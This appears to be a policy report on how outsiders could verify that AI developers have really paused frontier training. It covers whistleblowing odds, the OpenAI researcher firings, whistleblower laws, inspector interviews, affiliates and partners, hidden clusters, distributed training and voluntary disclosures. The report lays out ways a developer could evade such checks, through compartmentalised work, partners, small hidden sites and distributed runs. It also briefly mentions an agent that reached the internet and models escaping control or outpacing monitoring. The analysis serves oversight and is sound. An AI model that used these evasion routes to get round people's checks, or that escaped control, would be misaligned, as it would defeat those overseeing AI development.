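A developer can also choose who learns of a breach. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. Jasmine Wang, a signatory then at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of all staff at frontier developers, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. That suggests many employees would object to a secret run. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowing to work partly because the people carrying out a violation may themselves fear the technology. But if the developer knows who signed, it can leave them off the project. It can also divide the work so that most engineers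 see only a harmless part.

AI agents reduce the number of witnesses further. If they did nine-tenths of the work on a run that once needed 200 people, only 20 people would be involved, and the chance of a report would fall from 87% to 18%. Baker and colleagues suggest training these agents to refuse forbidden work and report it. A developer could remove that behavior, but the people who removed it would know about the breach.

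Shared decisions can also work in outsiders' favor. Once one employee has spoken, others may find it easier to confirm the story.

### How often insiders have exposed violations

No study gives a value for *p*. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of well-known whistleblowers. At least 90% were employees of the organization they exposed, and at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, though a third or more also had a grudge. Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67% of the cases. But the sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show how many others knew and said nothing.

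The cases also suggest that whistleblowing may be too slow to help verify a short pause. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but half of those first reports went to someone inside the organization. When the wrongdoing was ongoing and its end date was known, it typically lasted about three years.

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and credited employees with exposing about 17%. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. This is fairly good evidence that rewards help, but the study necessarily leaves out frauds that nobody discovered.

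Even when many people work on a secret program, it can take years for one of them to expose it. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union built up a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. The first senior scientist to reveal it to the West, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected only in 1989. If just 1,000 people had understood the program and each had had an independent 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, someone would almost certainly have done so in the first year. An American company can't imprison its engineers or stop them from leaving the country, so each engineer's chance of exposing a violation should be much higher, but the company can still divide up the work so that fewer of them understand the whole. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence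 agencies, which can recruit insiders or intercept messages without the violator's cooperation.

### OpenAI's disputes with its staff

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for feedback.

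A month later, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. In June, current and former staff published a letter about whistleblowers' lack of protection. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes their argument that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

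In early October 2026, while its September training pause was apparently still in force, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which examined OpenAI's records of the attack.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
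|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody gave him details or anything in writing |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She once needed the access for work, and could not get the IT staff to remove it |

These accounts from fired OpenAI employees come from KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and from Korbak's post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real reason OpenAI fired him was that he had warned it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

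OpenAI denies this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

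Neither side has published evidence that settles the matter. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't discuss, but employees deciding whether to report something have to judge by what they can see. CNBC (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. If he is right, the dismissals lowered *p* for many people, whatever OpenAI's motive. One of the researchers' fears did not come true, since OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, including METR.

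### Whether the law protects a report about a broken pause

Whistleblower laws generally protect reports of illegal conduct or serious danger, and breaking a voluntary promise may be neither.

| Law | Whom it protects | Where they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees, but not contractors | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | In force |
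| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | In force |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and contractors | A supervisor or public body | In force |
| European Union whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and relatives who work in the same field | The employer or a public authority, and the press in limited cases | Has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 |
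| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | People working on AI | Congress, the Justice Department or a manager | Bill in a Senate committee |

Under California's SB 53, a responsible employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who discovered a secret training run would struggle to show that a half-trained model posed such a danger.

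SB 53's ban on materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk gives employees a better basis for reporting. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees can report violations of SB 53 under the general whistleblower law. If a developer announced a pause as a safety measure and secretly kept training, an employee could plausibly report the announcement as a violation. The developer could answer that the pause had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, or that it had made the statement in good faith.

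The employee's case would be stronger if the pause were part of the safety framework that large developers must publish, because the California Legislature's text requires developers to follow their frameworks. But a developer may change its framework and then has 30 days to publish the new version, so if it dropped the pause in the first week, it might not have to tell anyone until the fifth.

Large developers must also let responsible employees report anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says the company must update the employee monthly and give its directors and officers a summary every quarter. During a six-week pause, the employee might get only one update, and the directors might not hear of the report until the pause had ended. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law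 Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that officers and directors don't receive reports that accuse them. This exclusion matters because a secret training run would probably need an executive's approval.

Neither California law includes outside evaluators such as METR among the people to whom employees can make protected reports, so an engineer who told METR about a forbidden run would probably not be protected. SB 53 does not protect the evaluators either, and California State Assembly records show that legislators removed contractors from its coverage. The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, though the employee can also sue for damages.

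New York also protects employees who report a substantial danger to the public, even if no law was broken, and LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person is enough. An employee would still have to connect the secret training to such a danger. In September 2026, California's governor signed laws creating a framework for independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors. CNBC's account doesn't mention a right for employees to report to these organizations or auditors.

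**European Union.** The AI Act does not make a voluntary pause binding, but it requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. An employee could therefore report a secret run of that size as a failure to notify, although it is doubtful whether the duty applies to a model the developer never intends to offer in Europe. The Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports online since November 2025. The EU's whistleblower directive works through the laws of EU countries, so an engineer in San Francisco would find it hard to use against an American employer.

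Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed it in committee in July 2026. The bill would protect people who report violations of federal law, security lapses or failures to respond to substantial dangers from AI. A report that a developer broke a promise to pause training would not qualify on that basis alone. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back and double the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

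Parties to a pause could close much of this gap by contract. The developer would promise not to punish anyone for reporting a suspected breach to a named evaluator, and would waive any confidentiality agreement that prevented such reports. Rewards are harder to arrange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, but breaking a voluntary pause may bring no penalty to share. The contract could instead require the developer to deposit reward money with a third party in advance. The evaluator would also need enough staff to review reports, because most lead nowhere. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 25,000 reports in 2024 and rewarded 47 people.

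### Interviews by an inspector

Interviews can help an inspector learn about a breach even from employees who would never report it, because people who agree on a false story must keep their answers consistent with one another and with the job records. Scher and Thiergart think governments could organize interviews within a year, and recommend holding them on neutral ground with guarantees for the interviewees' safety. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

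Suppose a developer has 400 technical employees, 20 of whom know about a secret run, and an inspector interviews 40 at random. The inspector has an 88% chance of interviewing at least one of the 20. But if each of the 20 has only a 20% chance of confessing or making a telling mistake when interviewed, the chance of discovering the run is about 33%. The inspector could improve the odds by interviewing more pretraining engineers and cluster managers, who are more likely to know.

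Specific questions work better than asking whether anyone has cheated. An inspector might ask an engineer which jobs she ran in the third week of the pause, then compare her answer with the scheduler's records. Baker and colleagues would also let employees check the developer's confidential declarations about their own work. In their design, an employee reads the declarations on a computer while representatives of both sides watch from where they can't see the screen. The inspector learns whether the declarations are accurate without reading them, and the developer can't see which entries the employee is studying.

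Interviews can also protect employees who want to report. If every relevant employee visits the inspector's office regularly and stays for the same length of time, the developer can't tell who has reported something. The developer might send impostors or leave out people who know too much. The inspector should therefore compare the developer's list of employees with publications and social media profiles, and test whether each person knows what someone in that job should know.

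Lie detectors would add little. Polygraphs are not reliable enough for screening, though Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

The two sides can agree on the questions in advance to protect trade secrets, but the developer must not be able to exclude questions about the pause. The inspector would also need more freedom to publish what employees say than Apollo has at OpenAI. The inspector should at least be able to state how many people it interviewed, how many refused to answer, and whether any contradicted the developer.

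## Affiliates, partners, overseas clusters and distributed training

A developer's employees could all truthfully tell an inspector that the company had trained no forbidden model while another company was training one on its behalf. An accurate chip census or compute ledger could also miss this training, since each covers only an agreed list of companies and sites. The specimen clause is meant to close this gap by covering "the Developer, its affiliates and anyone acting for them", but "affiliate" and "acting for" need definitions. Accountants and export-control officials have had to write similar definitions because businesses have long used separate firms to hide debts and avoid sanctions.

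### Subsidiaries and joint ventures

The simplest test is majority ownership. US sanctions automatically apply to any company in which sanctioned people or firms together own at least 50%, directly or through other companies. In September 2025 the Commerce Department adopted a similar rule for its export blacklist, but six weeks later suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce with China. An assessor can apply this test by adding up shareholdings, but it leaves out a company in which the developer owns 49% and chooses the managers.

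International accounting standards set no fixed ownership percentage above which one company must include another in its accounts. It must do so if it has power over the other's main activities, gains or loses with the other's results, and can use its power to affect them. The 49% owner would probably meet this test. In a true joint venture, two owners must agree on every major decision, so neither controls it alone. The terms of a pause therefore need to mention joint ventures separately. They could cover any company in which the developer can choose or veto what runs on the chips.

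The definition of an affiliate must also specify whether it includes a developer's shareholders. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so Amazon would not count as an affiliate under either test. If Amazon trained a large model for its own use in December, Anthropic would not have breached its commitment.

American listed companies publish a list of their significant subsidiaries, and shareholder agreements show who appoints the managers of a joint venture. An assessor could start with these documents and ask each company on the list for records of its chip purchases and for its rental contracts.

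### A partner that trains the model and licenses it back

A developer might own no part of the company that trains a model for it. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after using partnerships it did not formally control to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. American accounting rules written afterwards require a company to include another entity in its accounts if it directs that entity's most important activities and stands to gain or lose significantly from them, even if it holds few or no votes in the entity.

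By analogy, a partner's training run would count as the developer's if the developer directs the training and has a right to use the result. A right to use the result is not enough, because anyone may use a model that a rival has published. Microsoft is a harder case because it is a large shareholder in OpenAI, one of its suppliers, and has rights to its models until 2032. If the test considered only money and benefit, Microsoft could not pause unless OpenAI did too. But Microsoft does not direct OpenAI's research or treat OpenAI as a subsidiary in its accounts.

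License agreements and payments would show who can use a partner's model, and messages about its design would show who made the decisions. An assessor might also find the developer's code or checkpoints on the partner's machines, or the developer's engineers in the partner's offices. But the partner has made no promise to the assessor and could refuse to open its records. The developer should therefore have to disclose every agreement that gives it rights to a model someone else is training.

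### Compute rented through an intermediary

GPU-hours should be counted against the firm that uses the chips, even if another firm rents them. International lease accounting has a suitable test, which treats a company as leasing equipment if it can direct how the equipment is used and receives nearly all the benefit, whatever the contract calls the arrangement. Under such a rule, a developer's ledger would include the GPU-hours it used for training even if the cloud company billed someone else.

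The developer's payments to the intermediary or the cloud company's login records could reveal the arrangement. An intermediary that rents thousands of chips but has no product and no other customers would also deserve attention. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that cloud companies could cross-check their customers in this way if export rules covered remote access to chips.

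### A model or team acquired after the pause

A developer could acquire a new model without training one by buying a previously independent company that trained a large model during the pause. Accounting rules don't cover this case, because a buyer includes the acquired company's results only from the date of purchase. The pause would need a retroactive rule, such as one that treats any Large Model an acquired business trained during the pause as if the developer had trained it. The specimen clause's ban on building later models from weights produced during the pause would then apply.

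The rule also has to cover deals in which nobody buys a company. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a license to its models. Britain's competition regulator treated the deal as a merger and then approved it. The rule could likewise count the transfer of a team together with rights to its work as an acquisition.

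Acquisitions are fairly easy to detect because employees' job changes are public and large deals need regulatory approval. In the United States, the parties to such a deal must normally notify the government and wait 30 days before completing it. It is harder for the assessor to find out whether the developer arranged the purchase before or during the pause, which would suggest that the developer had influenced the training. Draft agreements and board papers would help date the plan.

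### Clusters in other countries

A pause that applied only to sites in one country would leave the developer free to train in another. American export rules address a similar problem by requiring a license, since October 2023, to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The specimen clause is broader still, because the words "on any hardware" cover the developer's chips in every country.

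Inspectors may still be unable to enter a foreign site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that need little or no access to the suspected country, methods that need its approval, and methods that depend on special rules for hardware. OpenAI announced plans in 2025 for a cluster in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 1 GW, and an American inspector there would need permission from the Emirati authorities and the site's owner. If a developer can't arrange such access before a pause begins, the assessor should count all the site's GPU-hours as unexplained.

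A developer that trains a model abroad can still leave evidence in its home country. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers with Nvidia chips. Such a project produces travel bookings, a rental contract and many witnesses.

Some chips go missing between the seller and their final destination. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At roughly $25,000 each, that is about 6,400 chips, nearly enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in six weeks. A well-known American developer can buy chips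 legally, so it doesn't need smuggled ones.

### How small a hidden site can be

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines whether governments could find every site large enough to break an international agreement. It divides enforcement into three sub-problems and sorts the measures in eight published proposals, including the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, by the sub-problems they address.

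| Sub-problem | Kinds of measure proposed | Most common measure | Does it fail for small clusters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules | 15 | On-site inspectors, in seven proposals | No, because inspectors can cut the power |
| Making sure that new chips go to monitored sites | 11 | A register of chip locations, in seven | Not while so few factories make the chips |
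| Finding existing chips at hidden sites | 8 | Satellite surveillance, in six | Yes, below about 10,000 H100-equivalents |

The eight proposals give the least coverage to finding hidden sites and illegally traded chips, the part of verification that fails first. Two include no measure for finding hidden sites, and only two include one for detecting illegal chip trading. Four would cap the size of a training run, but the caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

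Governments could shut down a monitored site if inspectors could not tell what it was doing, and could halt chip production if inspectors lost track of new chips. A halt would be feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced chips and only three companies make the fast memory those chips need. Neither measure works on existing chips that nobody can find. The table below shows why smaller sites are harder to find, with the last column calculated at 40% utilization.

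| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | FLOP in six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of this size | 1.45 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 1.45 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | 1.45 × 10²³ |

Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW, few enough for investigators to check individually. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as the smallest site in the table.

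Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which a measure stops working its "breaking point." In a summary of the paper, *Is a pause enforceable?*, they conclude that governments could probably enforce a pause as long as a forbidden run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This figure is based largely on one test, in which software analyzing satellite images found every data center above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge this and note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

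The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection. They base their upper limit on Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch could trace to the companies that owned them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be the upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it is also the total number of chips that the hypothetical developer in the earlier examples has.

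How much training a hidden site of this size could do also depends on how long the pause lasts. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, it could exceed the specimen clause's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days and SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ in about ten months.

### How distributed training works

Searching for large sites helps only if a large training run needs one, and distributed training, in which several sites train one model together, makes that less certain. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between a large company that links its own clusters and a community that pools its chips over the internet. Frontier developers already link their own clusters. Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several data centers, using very fast connections.

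In ordinary training, chips combine their updates after every step. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets sites work alone for much longer:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and receives its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains by itself for a set number of steps, often several hundred.
3. It calculates how far each weight has moved since the start of the round.
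4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. Every site applies the average to the old weights and starts the next round with the same model.

In its simplest form, the last step is:

**new weights = old weights + average change across all sites**

DiLoCo also gives extra force to changes that continue in the same direction from round to round, which improves the result.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that ordinary training of a model with 671 billion weights would take about 5,000 years over home internet connections, because each exchange of updates would take about eight days. Exchanging updates every 500 steps instead of after every one reduces the traffic 500-fold, which would cut the communication time to ten years. Newer methods also compress the updates more than 100-fold, which could cut it to about a month.

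These savings make training less efficient, because models trained separately at each site drift apart and the average of their weights is somewhat worse than a model trained in one place. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that trend continued, a run spread over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run at one site.

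### The largest distributed runs

The first DiLoCo experiments used models with at most 400 million weights. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the largest training run over the internet so far. Anyone with enough chips could join, and software scored each participant's updates to exclude bad ones.

| Run | Weights | Participants | Training FLOP | Result |
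|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups with 112 H100s in total | 6 × 10²² | Similar to an ordinary model that used about as much compute |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | Approved participants | About 3 × 10²³ | 24% on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Volunteers with at least eight Nvidia B200s each | About 5 × 10²³ | 67% on the same test, against 66% for Meta's Llama 2 70B |

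Covenant-72B's result is respectable for its size, since Llama 2, from 2023, was trained on nearly twice as much text. But Grok 4, from 2025, took about 1,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI found that training runs over the internet were growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold, but it doubts that internet projects will catch up this decade, because they would struggle to gather enough chips.

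Google's recent work is more relevant to a large developer. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that the company trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centers can often provide. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, the method scored 64.1% on average, against 64.4% for ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that the method matched ordinary training for models with up to 9 billion weights. Frontier models are far larger, and Google has not published a comparable test at that scale.

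Sites in this newer system don't wait for each other. If one fails, the rest continue, and the failed site can rejoin later. An inspector who found and switched off one site would therefore not stop the run.

Distributed training weakens any rule that exempts small sites, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If training across eight sites takes 1.5 times as much computation as training at one, a six-week run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs more than 10,000 chips instead of 6,900, so the run is easier to detect by counting chips. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that the efficiency loss becomes steep for the largest runs, and rates chip tracking and whistleblower programs among the best countermeasures. Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centers.

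When a single company trains one model across several sites, those sites have to share checkpoints and settings, so an embedded evaluator might also recognize the run from the records of any one of them.

### One company for weeks, or a state for years

A developer can't build a secret data center in six weeks, so it would need to have one already. The chips for a site with 10,000 H100s would cost about $250 million, or 2.5% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. An expense of that size might not stand out in the developer's accounts, but the chip seller, the builders, the electricity company and the site's staff would all have to keep quiet. In six weeks, the site could train a model with only about a thirtieth of Grok 4's training compute, which is a fairly modest gain for the risk to the developer's reputation.

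Partners, intermediaries and acquisitions are more realistic ways to continue training during a short pause because they rely on chips that are already running. A partner's run may have started long before the pause. Epoch AI expects frontier training runs to approach nine months, beyond which they stop making economic sense, and a six-week pause is only about 15% of that. If the pause defines the developer too narrowly, the developer might be able to use a partner, or buy a company afterwards, without making a false statement. An assessor should obtain a list of the developer's partners, model licenses and planned acquisitions before the pause begins.

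A government that breaks an agreement over several years has more options. It can build dedicated sites, collect smuggled chips and order utilities and cloud companies to keep quiet. It can also train more slowly. At today's pace of progress, a run longer than about four and a half months would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods. Rahman estimates that under an agreement that slowed this progress, a secret run could last about two years and still be worthwhile. In that time, 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization. But a longer operation gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more time to expose it.

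## What a developer could disclose, and how the checks combine

A developer could list its partners and overseas clusters in an afternoon, which could save an outsider weeks of searching. But such a list is good evidence that training has stopped only if a developer that was still training would have found it hard to produce. Much of what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their pauses does not meet that standard.

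### The delay in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic disclosed its delay to investors five weeks before Amodei's essay. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, according to techtrenches.dev, the company said that it had put off pretraining its next base model by "more than a month" to better protect its weights against theft. It listed the delay among its risk factors, which fill nearly a third of the 335-page document, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. The filing describes a late start rather than a halt, so the word "pause" in that headline is misleading.

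The filing and the essay probably describe the same delay, but in the essay it lasts at least six weeks and is also meant to improve alignment. Anthropic may have lengthened the delay in November or just described it more fully.

Securities law gives the earlier statement some weight. The Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in the offering sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They would generally have to prove intent or recklessness if the false statement were in an essay. A delay to the next model is very likely material, because models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to check the sentence, with $81.3 billion at stake in the offering.

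The company also had little to gain from inventing a delay at that point. Mowshowitz, whose newsletter is quoted earlier as thezvi, thinks Anthropic used the filing to look as much like a normal company as possible and played down its willingness to pay for safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

But a prospectus has to be accurate when the share sale is registered, which for Anthropic was shortly before trading began on 19 November. If the company had quietly started pretraining in December, the sentence might still have been true when investors relied on it. Investors can also recover only their losses, and they may have lost nothing if the developer is secretly ahead of schedule and has a better product than it admitted. They would have a strong case only if the share price fell when the lie was exposed. Anthropic also hadn't published a planned start date, so investors had no baseline for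 measuring the delay.

### OpenAI's accounts and its perplexity scores

OpenAI has disclosed more than Anthropic about what set off its pauses and what work continued, but less about when training resumed. Its accounts have also become less precise. In September it listed training, evaluation and some inference as paused, and described the agent that had reached the internet. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, describes a pause in "training and evaluation of our most capable models to undertake safety and security work", but leaves out the incident and the dates. Neither company appears to have published how many chips it took off training.

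OpenAI has been more open about its progress in pretraining. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The figures are logarithms:

**log-perplexity = −average of ln(p)**

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower score is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If these use natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.76 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.1 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.7 for GPT-3.5. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits until they can monitor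 their models better.

UA.News reported that OpenAI promises to publish such results regularly. In its statement, OpenAI said only that it "decided to publish our perplexity progress over time" and gave no schedule. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that the proposal also does not specify who would verify that a developer had met the conditions for going further.

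According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. One reason is that each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-character passage into 300 tokens and scores 0.80, while another splits it into 250 longer tokens and scores 0.96. Multiplying each score by the number of tokens gives 240 for both, so the models predict the passage equally well. Dividing that total by the number of characters removes the difference. Scores would still depend on the test text, which for OpenAI is a held-out snapshot of its own code, so an auditor would have to test every company's models on the same text and make sure that none had trained on it.

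Comparability matters less for checking one developer's pause, because an evaluator can compare the developer's newest base model with its previous one. A clear drop in perplexity would suggest that pretraining had taken place in between. But a developer can leave its best model out of the series, and perplexity reveals little about post-training. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's graph, although they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, though a change of tokenizer may have distorted the older scores. A developer could make similar progress during a pause without much change in perplexity.

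### Six voluntary disclosures

The table lists six things a willing developer could disclose, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Disclosure | Cost to the developer | Could it do the same while still training? |
|---|---|---|
| A dated plan, lodged in advance with a third party | Almost nothing if the plan stays sealed | Yes, but it would have to invent the plan months ahead and make it fit its chip orders |
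| The exact scope of the pause | It can't reinterpret its promise later | Yes, though a precise claim is easier to prove false |
| Staff and compute reassigned | Slower research, and rivals learn its priorities | Yes, if it moves only a small share |
| A summary of the compute ledger | Staff time, and rivals learn its research budget | Yes, but the false entries would have to agree with bills and meter readings |
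| Access for an auditor | Risk to trade secrets, and senior employees' time | Only if it could hide the run from the auditor |
| Notice before resuming | Possible delay to the next model | Yes, unless the auditor also controls how the next run starts |

A sealed plan would have answered the main objection to Anthropic's announcement. If the company had filed its schedule with METR in September, METR could later have confirmed that pretraining was due to start in November. A third party that holds sealed plans must also state how many it has from the developer. Otherwise the developer could file one plan with a November start and another with a January start, then reveal whichever suited it.

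Staff transfers are weak evidence that a developer has stopped training. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so the 100 or more it is now moving to safety work are about 2% of its staff. The company also says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. That supports its stated reason for the delay, but it could have fixed them while pretraining continued.

A promise to give notice before training delays a developer most when the pause has no fixed end. If a developer finished its security work on 5 January and had promised 14 days' notice, it could not start training until the 19th. The notice period gives the auditor time to inspect the starting weights and supply the random number that sets the order of the training data. Without those steps, the developer could give notice of a run that it had already begun.

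Timing affects the value of every disclosure. Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, but Amodei did not publicly describe the cost of that decision until October. By then, nobody could inspect what the company had done in the spring.

### Trade secrets, security and competition law

A ledger summary could show a rival how much a developer spends on reinforcement learning, and a list of restricted clusters could show a thief where the most valuable weights are. In Anthropic's case, publishing which protections were still unfinished would defeat the purpose of the delay. It makes more sense to give the details to an auditor bound by confidentiality and publish only the conclusions. But an auditor holding several developers' records becomes an attractive target for spies, so keeping the records on each developer's own systems may be safer.

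Sharing information with rivals also brings antitrust risk. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement among AI companies to slow development as a restriction of output. If the court decided that restricting output was the agreement's only purpose, safety reasons would probably not make it lawful. The firm contrasts a promise that "we will collectively slow capability development" with joint safety research in which each company sets its own schedule. Existing legal protections for research ventures only partly cover such arrangements.

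Even public announcements of when training will stop and start could draw an antitrust complaint if competitors began adjusting their dates in response to one another's. In 1992 the US Justice Department sued eight airlines for using advance notices of fare changes, posted in a shared database, to coordinate their prices. Giving notice only to the auditor avoids most of this risk. Holland & Knight notes that embedded evaluators don't require competitors to coordinate, so each developer could decide on its own to pause and let its auditor publish whether it had done so.

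### Six layers, and which of them fail together

Since no single disclosure or check is sufficient, Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification for agreements between states. Ideally, each layer could verify compliance by itself, which would require showing that declared training took place as described, that the resulting models have the required properties, that known data centers' computing time is accounted for, and that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips. The last column of the table is an inference from the weaknesses they list.

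| Layer | Main weakness | Likely to fail together with |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Untrustworthy suppliers, insecure existing chips | No other layer, on declared chips |
| Network taps | Methods for analyzing the traffic are unfinished | Sensors, if both rely on the same trusted computers |
| Power and other sensors, with repeated calculations | Inspectors can't yet estimate precisely how much computing a job needs | Network taps |
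| Whistleblowers | A violator may need only a few loyal people | Interviews |
| Interviews | Accomplices may lie well | Whistleblowers |
| National intelligence | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Whistleblowers and interviews, if it relies on recruiting insiders |

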